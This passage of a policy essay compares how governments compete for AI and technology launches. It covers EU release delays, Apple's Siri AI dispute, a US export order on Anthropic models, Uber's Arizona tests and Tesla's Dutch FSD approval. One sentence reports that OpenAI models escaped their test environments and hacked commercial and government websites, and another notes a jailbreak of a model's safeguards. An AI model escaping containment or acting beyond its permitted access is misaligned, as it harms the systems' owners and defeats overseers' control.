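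GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed any model. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported this as the study's main result. But the Act had little time to have an effect. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so they applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the authorities could not enforce them until August 2026. John Lidiard, a co-author of the study, said that policymakers should consider delayed access when designing AI rules (Markeviciute, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

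GovAI's sample covers four American companies, so it has no releases from Chinese developers or from European ones such as Mistral. It is also limited to language models, so it excludes OpenAI's video generator Sora, which was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Because GovAI measured delays relative to the United States, its percentages would not capture a model released late to Americans.

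### A launch-order effect without a safety gap

These findings support the view that regulation has a modest effect on launch order. Regulation was the main cause of delay in 56 of 750 cases (about 7%), counting each of the four companies' releases once for the EU and once for the UK.

GovAI recorded release dates and the reasons for them, but not how dangerous or how well tested each model was. Its findings therefore do not show a selection effect on safety, which would require evidence that models that were worse on these measures went disproportionately to the lenient jurisdiction. The main reason GovAI found, data protection, concerns where a developer got its training data and how it used them. A model trained on people's social media posts might break European privacy law and still refuse every request for help with a cyberattack, while a model trained on lawfully obtained data might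 help readily.

Models with legally doubtful training data may have reached Americans first. Since privacy violations are a harm, this would mean Americans were exposed to one kind of harm first, but not that they were the first to get the models most likely to cause a disaster.

The leading model was late only once in the EU and never in the UK. If developers had been steering their most dangerous models away from Europe, the most capable ones should have been late most often, since capability is a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. The finding is weak evidence against a selection effect, because for most of the period neither side of the Atlantic had a binding safety requirement that a developer could avoid by launching on the other. The enforcement of the AI Act since August 2026 may create such a difference. Repeating the study in a year or two could then test for selection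 properly, if it also recorded what safety testing each model had undergone.

### Siri on the Mac but not on the iPhone

Apple is outside GovAI's sample, but it had the most public dispute over a European delay in 2026. On 8 June it presented Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, and said that European iPhones and iPads would not get it that year. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest technology platforms, known as gatekeepers. A gatekeeper that controls an operating system must let rival developers use the same functions that its own products use. Fines for breaking the law can reach 10% of a gatekeeper's worldwide turnover.

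Apple argues that the EU's reading of this rule would give any company's assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps. Someone who hijacked such an assistant could steal passwords or alter files. Apple says it designed a safer alternative, the Trusted System Agent, that would have given rival assistants access to the same functions as Siri AI. It proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU immediately and introduce this alternative over 18 months, but says the Commission rejected this and every other proposal.

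The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* gives a different account, in which nothing in the DMA prohibits Siri AI and Apple alone decided to withhold it. Rivals' access would depend on the user's consent, and a gatekeeper may take security measures if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. In the Commission's view, Apple offered no concrete proposal that complied with the law and instead asked for an exemption of at least 18 months, long enough to entrench its own assistant. A Commission spokesman compared this to asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

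Outsiders cannot easily check either version. The Commission's competition department refused a request for the correspondence between Apple and the Commission, according to AsktheEU's *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*.

Apple did announce Siri AI for Macs in Europe. The Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA, but not the Mac's. Data protection law applies to Macs as well, and unfinished software would have been a problem on both Macs and iPhones, so the DMA, or Apple's reading of it, is the most likely reason for the assistant's absence from European iPhones.

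The DMA may not be the only reason Apple withheld Siri AI in the EU. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) suggests that Apple used the law as an excuse because the product was unfinished and the test version lacked many languages. It notes that Google offers its Gemini assistant in Europe without certain extras. Chen's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (2026) reports that Apple also withheld Siri AI from iPhones in China, where the DMA does not apply.

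The two sides' accounts are more compatible than they seem. The law allowed Apple to launch, but on a condition that Apple considered too costly or too dangerous, so Europeans had to wait. The law therefore affected the order of launch. This isn't evidence that Apple released a less safe product where the rules were more lenient, because the rule concerns competitors' access, not the safety of Siri AI. If Apple's security argument is right, complying with the stricter law would make the product riskier.

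Relations have since improved. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, spoke with Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). Apple released its autumn software in September, and in October it added a line to its small print saying that it was working constructively with the EU (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*). On 2 November Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones, and mobiFlip guessed that it would arrive in spring 2027.

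The terms of any agreement will matter more than the date. If the Commission accepts a transition period like the one it refused in June, it will have relaxed its application of a law to obtain a launch, which would be some evidence of a standards effect. If Apple instead opens the same functions to its rivals from the first day, the regulator of a large market will have kept its standard.

### Eighteen days in June

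In the disputes over data protection and Siri, the government of the country receiving the product set the conditions. In June 2026 the developer's own government set them, and its decision applied to every country at once.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department directive that used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. US law can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner in the country as an export, so the directive also covered foreign residents and Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic concluded that it had to disable both models for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Its less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

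The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Fable 5 was built on Mythos, and its safeguards were meant to keep the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak worked only in one narrow case and could get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not placed under such controls. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with clear and fair procedures.

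Some observers doubted that security was the real motive for the order. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on one company or an extreme form of national security policy. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by calling Mythos too dangerous for general release. OpenAI's experience two weeks later suggests that the government was not concerned only about Anthropic. But if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the treatment of GPT-5.5 is hard to explain on technical grounds.

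The government relaxed the order in stages. By 27 June, it had cleared Mythos 5 for trusted cybersecurity users but still restricted Fable 5, according to *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026). This first group was more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the government lifted the controls and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

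The FDA could keep Nanostim out of ordinary use in American hospitals, but St. Jude, an American company, sold it in Europe anyway. Anthropic, by contrast, could not have avoided the June order by launching in Europe, because the order covered foreign users wherever they were. To escape such a control, a developer would have to move its staff, computers and model to another country, and moving the model would itself be an export.

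The order in which organisations regained access to Mythos 5 also shows that a country can get a model first without having lenient rules. American organisations got it back before anyone else, although the United States was the country restricting it. A government can impose strict export controls and still give its own companies access first.

### GPT-5.6 and testing before release

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same control. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations that the government had vetted. According to RANE, a risk-analysis company, OpenAI did not want such vetting to become the long-term norm but considered it the best way to reach a wider release. The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

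The government did not order OpenAI to do this, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two newest products overnight. A company is more likely to comply with a request when the government has recently shown what it can do without the company's consent. RANE warned that limits on release and export could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad.

Testing remained formally voluntary, as in the 30-day scheme that President Trump's order of 2 June had requested. After the standoff, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so they could look for weaknesses. It also said it would assign research teams to the work and develop, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

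Anthropic had commercial reasons to cooperate. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing shortly before the order, and Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown could threaten those plans. Testing in advance means that disputes arise before the model has customers. A failed private test delays its developer by a few weeks, whereas Anthropic says Fable 5 already had hundreds of millions of users when it went offline.

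Pre-release testing changes the order of launches when it leads to a staged release and the government vets the first recipients, as it did with GPT-5.6. Domestic companies then have an advantage, since officials know them and can hold them to account. If officials instead test a model for 30 days and the developer then releases it everywhere, Americans and Europeans wait equally long.

A developer can also hold a model back voluntarily. The Euronews article *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) reported in late September that OpenAI had delayed a launch after weeks of criticism. Its models had escaped from their test environments and hacked into commercial and government websites.

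### Europe's wait for Mythos 5

There were no late public releases in early 2026, but developers changed how they released their most sensitive models. GovAI notes that several of these, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, went only to selected users under trusted-access programmes. Neither a company in Lyon nor one in Denver can simply sign up for such a model, because access depends on being selected.

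Anthropic promised the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos 5 in June, but ENISA obtained it only in September, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The first selected partners had received access three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that negotiations took five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The EU still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

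The export order can explain only part of this wait, since the order lasted 18 days and the wait about 90. The rest may be due to the negotiations over terms, or to caution by Anthropic or the American government. European law is an unlikely cause, because EU officials were asking for the model.

The delay may have reduced safety, because a defender who gets Mythos three months late has three months less to find and repair weaknesses in software. Launching a product first in one country usually exposes people there to its risks before anyone else. With a tool like Mythos, the first users also gain protection, provided that they are defenders and the model does not leak. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now limit European access to frontier AI more than regulation does.

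### Weights that anyone can download

All these controls depend on the developer, or a cloud company, running the model on its own computers. They do not apply to an open-weight release, because anyone can download the files as soon as they are published. The model therefore becomes available in nearly all jurisdictions at the same time.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. The security firm Palo Alto Networks found R1 highly susceptible to jailbreaking, according to CEPS (2026). A European authority could order DeepSeek to close its own app to Europeans, but Europeans could still run the weights on their own computers or use another company's service built on them. R1 is old for the field, but CEPS describes Chinese open-weight models as catching up with American models in capability while their safeguards remain weaker.

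Access to an open-weight model can still differ between countries. A developer may offer a hosted version in one country before it publishes the weights, or exclude a country in the licence. The exclusion can deter a bank or a hospital, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it probably won't deter a criminal. Running a large model also requires suitable hardware, so people in some countries can use it sooner than people in others.

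The AI Act does cover these models. According to CEPS, open-source general-purpose models are exempt from some of its duties unless they count as a systemic risk. But the Act is hard to enforce against a developer with no office, staff or sales in Europe, because fines are hard to collect.

An open-weight release works much like a CE marking that is valid in every country, except that no other government has agreed to recognise it. Only the state where the developer is based has much power over the decision to release, and that state bears a limited share of any harm. If the harm fell evenly on the world's population, even China would bear only about 17% of it.

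A developer that publishes a model's files for download has no reason to look for a lenient country to release them in, because the files reach every country anyway. To take advantage of looser rules, it would have to choose where to be based. A government that wants a say over such a model before its release needs the developer to be on its territory, so it has a reason to compete for developers as well as launches.

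## What governments offer to attract AI deployment

Among AI products, governments have competed most openly for driverless cars. A company can make a language model available to users in a state without the state's invitation, but it needs access to public roads to test a driverless car, and a governor can offer that access.

### Uber moves to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit California required. IBTimes UK reported that witnesses saw some of the cars run red lights. The state threatened legal action and then revoked the cars' registrations. The Drive reported that California was willing to allow the tests if Uber applied for the permit, as twenty other companies had, but Uber had no plans to apply.

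Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, urged Uber on social media to leave California for his state, according to AP's *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (2016). *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reports that the cars left by truck one day after the shutdown in California. In a statement quoted by VOA, Ducey welcomed them with "open arms and wide open roads" and accused California of holding back innovation with bureaucracy and regulation.

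Ducey had set Arizona's rules in an executive order of August 2015. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later reviewed them and found only one requirement about automated driving. Somebody, inside the car or elsewhere, had to direct its movement if necessary. Companies did not have to apply before they started testing.

Uber's move was regulatory arbitrage, and Ducey named California as his competitor. But he did not weaken a rule to attract the cars, because his order was already sixteen months old and Arizona had no stricter rule to relax. Uber also had other ties to the state, including a partnership with the University of Arizona announced in 2015. California's permit was a small obstacle, since Uber obtained one in March 2017.

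### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph. A car braking hard from that speed can stop in about three seconds.

But Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software classified the woman at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict where she was going. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then the car could have avoided her only by braking harder than Uber's design allowed. Uber had programmed it to rely on the human operator in that situation instead of braking hard.

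The operator was looking down at her phone. She had looked toward it for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber had put two people in each car until the previous autumn, when it cut the crew to one so that it could run more cars. It had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

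The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It lists Uber's inadequate safety culture and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing" among the contributing factors.

Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but Arizona's general rules stayed light. On 1 March, Ducey had ordered companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that they met certain basic requirements, but officials had no process for checking these statements. Companies with an operator in the car did not have to file anything. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate it before granting a permit.

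California's permit probably would not have prevented the death. By the time of the crash, Uber was also testing in San Francisco under a permit, so the permit process had not screened out its poor safety practices. California mainly required insurance, trained operators, and reports of crashes and human takeovers. Uber had at first refused to apply when twenty other companies had done so, and it also turned out to have a weak safety culture. This fits the selection effect, but it is evidence from only one company.

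### California limits Waymo

California has since used its authority over a much larger operator. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, Fortune reported.

Waymo's reaction was very different from Uber's in 2016. Waymo stopped offering its freeway service everywhere instead of moving it to more welcoming states, so one large state's restriction coincided with a stricter practice nationwide. Waymo may also have paused the service because the same software was driving in every state and would have made the same mistakes in each.

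The restriction was narrow, because Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, so a complete ban could have led to more injuries.

### Tesla and the Dutch regulator

For driver-assistance software, Europe and the United States have swapped the roles they had in medical devices. American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards, while European authorities must approve a system in advance, as the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, explains. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. Americans have had FSD since the end of 2020, according to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*. The Netherlands approved a European version more than five years later, in April 2026.

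Tesla needed one national authority to examine FSD and then sponsor it for approval across the EU. RDW tested it for more than 18 months on a track and on public roads. It then used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval rules, an exception for technologies that the common rules do not yet cover. The approval was valid only in the Netherlands, although other countries could choose to recognise it.

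European carmakers and importers pay for these reviews, and *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails obtained by Reuters that show how Tesla used this to press the Dutch regulator, RDW. In November 2024 a Tesla employee told RDW that the company's leadership would "measure the goodwill" of the regulator by whether testing began that month. In April 2025 Tesla objected to a bill of €365,000 for five months' work and said it would not pay until it received an hour-by-hour account. A week later an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how RDW might reduce its effort. RDW also offered to monitor some tests remotely instead of sending an inspector.

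Tesla's safety evidence was weak. *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (Claims Journal, 2026), a reprint of the Reuters investigation, reports that the company compared Full Self-Driving (FSD) cars driven by its own professional drivers with ordinary customers' Teslas. The FSD cars had covered too few miles to yield a crash rate, so Tesla counted behaviour such as honking and hard braking. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that the study gave no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that regulators withheld RDW's data under pressure from the company, so outsiders could not easily check it.

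RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of its work and does not compromise its independence. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW said it had collected and assessed its own data as well as Tesla's. According to *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval.

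The emails are good evidence that Tesla bargained with RDW over how thorough its review would be, and that RDW made some concessions. They are much weaker evidence of competition between governments, because nothing published from them shows that RDW feared losing Tesla to another country's authority. Tesla had also used RDW for its European approvals for years, so its choice of the Netherlands does not suggest that it was looking for a lenient reviewer.

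### What the other European countries did

A CE marking forced every member state to admit a device, but other countries could decide for themselves whether to follow the Dutch in accepting Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had accepted it by mid-June (Shahan, *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium*, 2026). By late November nearly a dozen countries had accepted it, including Italy, the largest of them (Reuters, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). Many of their regulators relied heavily on the Dutch research, so there were fewer independent reviews than acceptances.

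Sweden's transport authority wanted the EU to reject Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software unless Tesla removed its ability to break speed limits (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). France also had concerns. Germany has backed EU-wide approval but has not recognised the Dutch approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). In September, the German transport ministry and Tesla agreed that FSD could exceed the speed limit by up to 10%. Tesla also offered to rename it "Tesla Assisted Driving" because the ministry considered the original name misleading.

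In November RDW approved changes Tesla had requested, including a cut from 50% to 10% in how far the car may exceed the speed limit (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, the highest speed falls from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. Tesla gave up the wider margin in its Dutch approval because it wanted votes from stricter countries. Patients in Germany had no such protection when BSI certified Nanostim.

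Approval across the EU needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 countries, together holding 65% of the population. France and Sweden have less than a fifth of the population between them, so they would need allies to block it. As of 1 December the vote had not taken place but might take place on 15 December, according to a *Q&A* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group.

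### Waivers and sandboxes

One incentive governments offer developers of frontier models is a waiver, which excuses a company from a particular rule for a limited time. Governments often call such a scheme a sandbox, but they also use that word for supervised testing in which every rule still applies.

Utah has used a waiver to relax a safety rule for an AI service. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor's decision in each case. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement made Utah the first American state where patients could use such a service. The state justified it mainly by cost and access to care, and less by rivalry with other states. The waiver covers a medical application, and state waivers of this kind do not affect where the general-purpose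 models behind such products are first released.

The British government proposed a broader scheme, the AI Growth Lab, in October 2025. It would let officials suspend or adjust specific rules while companies tested AI products under supervision. Ministers presented it mainly as a way to reduce bureaucracy and raise growth. In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill in September 2025 that would let companies seek two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. He cited competition with China as one reason. Either proposal could weaken safety rules, depending on which rules officials agreed to waive.

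The sandboxes in the EU's AI Act give companies less. A company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any harm to others. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, pairs companies that use generative AI with specialists who test their applications. Singapore does compete for AI business, but this sandbox offers companies better testing and waives no rules.

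### Promises of light regulation

A government can also promise not to regulate much. The clearest British example is a postponed AI bill. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly because they worried that regulation could make Britain less attractive to AI companies and partly to stay close to the Trump administration.

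This is closer than any of the waivers to a case of competition affecting frontier AI standards, because the planned rule covered the models themselves and the reported reason for not adopting it was competition for companies. But that reason came from unnamed sources. Failing to adopt a new rule is also less definite than removing an existing requirement, as Japan did for cell therapies.

The EU has postponed parts of the AI Act, a law it had already passed. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and lawmakers agreed to it in 2026. Most of the duties will now start in December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices, the start date moved by a year, to August 2028.

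The Commission gave two reasons for the delay: the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready, and simpler rules would make European companies more competitive. The late standards would have been a problem even if Europe had no rivals, as would the shortage of notified bodies under the MDR. The delay weakened safety rules for a time, and rivalry was part of the official case for it. However, it left the separate duties for general-purpose models in place, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026 as planned. The delay therefore offered little or nothing to a developer deciding where to first release a frontier model.

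### Limits on stricter local law

In the United States, the federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI more strictly. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

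President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

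An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this one made such laws harder for states to keep. The stated justification was a race with adversaries, but that race was over which country leads in AI, not where companies launch. Most leading developers were already American and releasing their models at home, so the order was hardly needed to attract first deployments from abroad.

### Power, land and public contracts

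Many of the largest inducements have nothing to do with safety rules. In January 2025 the British government announced AI Growth Zones, where data centres get faster planning decisions and better access to electricity. A month later the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. In July 2025 President Trump ordered quicker federal permits for data centres. His order relaxed some environmental review but no rules about how AI models behave.

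Gulf governments have offered cheap energy, land and capital on a larger scale. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster on a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's technology regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let some data centres in the country operate under a foreign country's law. That would be a large legal concession, but it mainly concerns control of the data.

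A government can attract a data centre without getting the first release of a model. A developer can use computers in Abu Dhabi to answer requests from users in India or Kenya, yet launch the model in the United States and decide from California which countries get access. Having a developer's office does not guarantee an early release either. OpenAI opened offices in London and Dublin in 2023, but its video generator Sora was still unavailable in Britain and the EU in January 2025. Counts of data centres or jobs therefore cannot show that a jurisdiction is attracting early or risky launches, although a government that hosts a data centre may gain some influence because it could cut the power or seize the machines.

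Public contracts are more closely tied to how a model may be used. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's own limits on military uses. A customer that large can press a company to loosen its safeguards without changing any law, even if no foreign rival is involved.

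### Do strict rules drive developers away?

Developers often warn that strict rules drive companies, investors and engineers to other countries by adding cost and delay. According to this argument, the strict country loses jobs, taxes and influence over the technology. Models still arrive from places with weaker rules, so safety could end up worse than before.

Some evidence supports this. Uber did leave California, and about half of the device manufacturers in MedTech Europe's survey said they had made or would make Europe a lower priority for new approvals. But companies also threaten to leave more often than they do. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to go. GovAI later found that nearly nine in ten releases by the main American developers reached the EU on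 time.

A developer that moves out of a state escapes only the rules that apply to companies based there or to work done there. If a rule covers every model offered to the state's residents, a developer that moves its headquarters to Texas still has to comply or give up those customers. Withdrawing from a large market currently costs far more than complying with most AI laws, but it becomes more attractive if the law requires a long and expensive trial, as the FDA does for high-risk implants.

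*Mutually Assured Deregulation* is a reply to a particular version of the argument, in which safety rules endanger a country because they help its rivals to overtake it. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that it depends on three assumptions, and rejects all of them:

- Moving faster gives a country a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
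- Regulation slows innovation substantially. Abiri points to research on environmental rules, which generally finds small effects on competitiveness and some encouragement of cleaner technology.
- A lead gained without safeguards makes a country safer. In Abiri's view it spreads tools for disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and later leads to systems that nobody can control.

If every government reasons in the same way, each removes safeguards to keep up and all of them become less safe.

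However, a government that values even a brief lead has more reason to resist a safety review when rivals are close. If a country's best developer is six months ahead, a one-month review uses up a sixth of the lead. If rivals are only two months behind, the same review uses up half of it. Abiri can answer this objection only if the third assumption also fails. The evidence on environmental rules is also indirect, because a factory that has to fit a filter can still sell its goods the same day, while a developer has to wait for approval before it can sell at all.

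Abiri's claim that the harm crosses borders is more convincing. Dropping its safeguards does not protect a country from the models its rivals then release without any. But this is a reason for governments to act together, and each still has an incentive to let the others go first.

### Three states that regulated anyway

Competition for AI developers does not always prevent safety rules. California, which has the most developers to lose, became the first American state with a law on frontier AI safety when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, shortly after Executive Order 14365, and Illinois followed in July 2026. New York and Illinois acted while the federal government was threatening to sue states that pass such laws and withhold money from them.

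The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Illinois also requires independent audits, but none of the three states requires a licence before release. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, and the law's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The fine is therefore at most 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue, which gives companies little reason to leave but also limited reason to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed in California since SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

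Lawmakers had considered stricter versions. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to get outside audits and be able to shut a model down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. OpenAI had warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, but Newsom's stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. In New York, Hochul secured amendments that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law and reduced the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million. She presented this as a step towards a common standard.

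Fear of losing developers may have influenced how strict these laws were, though it did not prevent them. The publicly stated reasons do not show whether it did, because a governor who wants to keep an industry can usually find another objection to a bill. Lobbying by companies already in the state could also have produced the same compromises, even if no rival jurisdiction had made an offer.

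## Whether paid AI auditors could repeat the notified-body problem

Several schemes for checking AI, some already law, rely on private assessors, as Europe does for medical devices. In most of these schemes, the company under review chooses and pays its assessor.

### When the EU AI Act requires a notified body

The provider of a "high-risk" AI system, usually the company that sells it, must show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements before it goes on the market. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the type of check depends on what the system is for.

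For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the provider checks its own system. The main exception is biometric systems, which identify or categorise people by their bodies or infer their emotions. Their providers need a notified body unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Those standards are late, as the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges, so the first biometric providers may have to use a notified body.

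AI built into a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's usual assessment procedure. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, object that this classifies systems by the product's dangers and gives too little weight to the AI's. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which vets private assessors and would probably gain work if more systems needed a private assessor.

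General-purpose models, including frontier models, do not need a notified body. A developer would need one only for a high-risk product built on its model, such as a tool for recognising emotions. Even then, the Commission would usually carry out the assessment itself, since its AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The largest AI companies may therefore have the least opportunity to choose their own assessor.

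Other providers "may choose any of the notified bodies", unless the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, in which case a public authority assesses it. Under Annex VII of the Act, a provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another body, so it cannot apply to several at once. As with devices, a company can still ask several bodies what they would require before applying to one.

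Under the Act, a notified body must tell the others when it refuses, suspends or withdraws a certificate, but not when a provider withdraws an application before a decision. Article 53 of the MDR requires notice in that case too. Without it, a provider that expects a refusal could withdraw and apply to another body that hasn't been told of the first application.

Supervision under the Act is stronger than it was under the device directives. Other member states and the Commission can object before a new notified body starts work, and the Commission can withdraw a designation if the national authority fails to act. Notified bodies may not offer consultancy services and generally must carry liability insurance. But the Act does not generally require foreign assessors to join the inspections, although joint inspections found faults at every medical-device notified body they covered.

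There seems to be no official count of the notified bodies designated under the AI Act by late 2026, but the number is probably very small. In March the testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first to win accreditation for biometric AI. Accreditation attests to a body's competence, but only a notified body may carry out the Act's third-party assessments, according to *Notification*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. By mid-June only nine member states had named both authorities the Act requires, one to designate notified bodies and one to supervise the market, according to the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, expected in May that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027.

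*Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reported that Team-NB had already warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the Act. A shortage would cause delays, but it would also limit shopping around for an assessor for a while, as the queues under the MDR probably did.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which the laws in California and New York do not (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The duty begins on 1 January 2028 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed a threshold of computing power (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

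The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor does not need a licence, but it must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Didech, a lawmaker who backed the bill, expected small specialist firms and large international accounting firms to do the audits, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

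The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework covering the required topics and has followed it. The developer writes this framework and sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than one with a demanding one. European device law had a similar weakness, because manufacturers defined how their own implants were meant to perform. But an unfavorable audit does not block a release, so a developer has less to gain from a lenient auditor than a device maker had from a lenient notified body.

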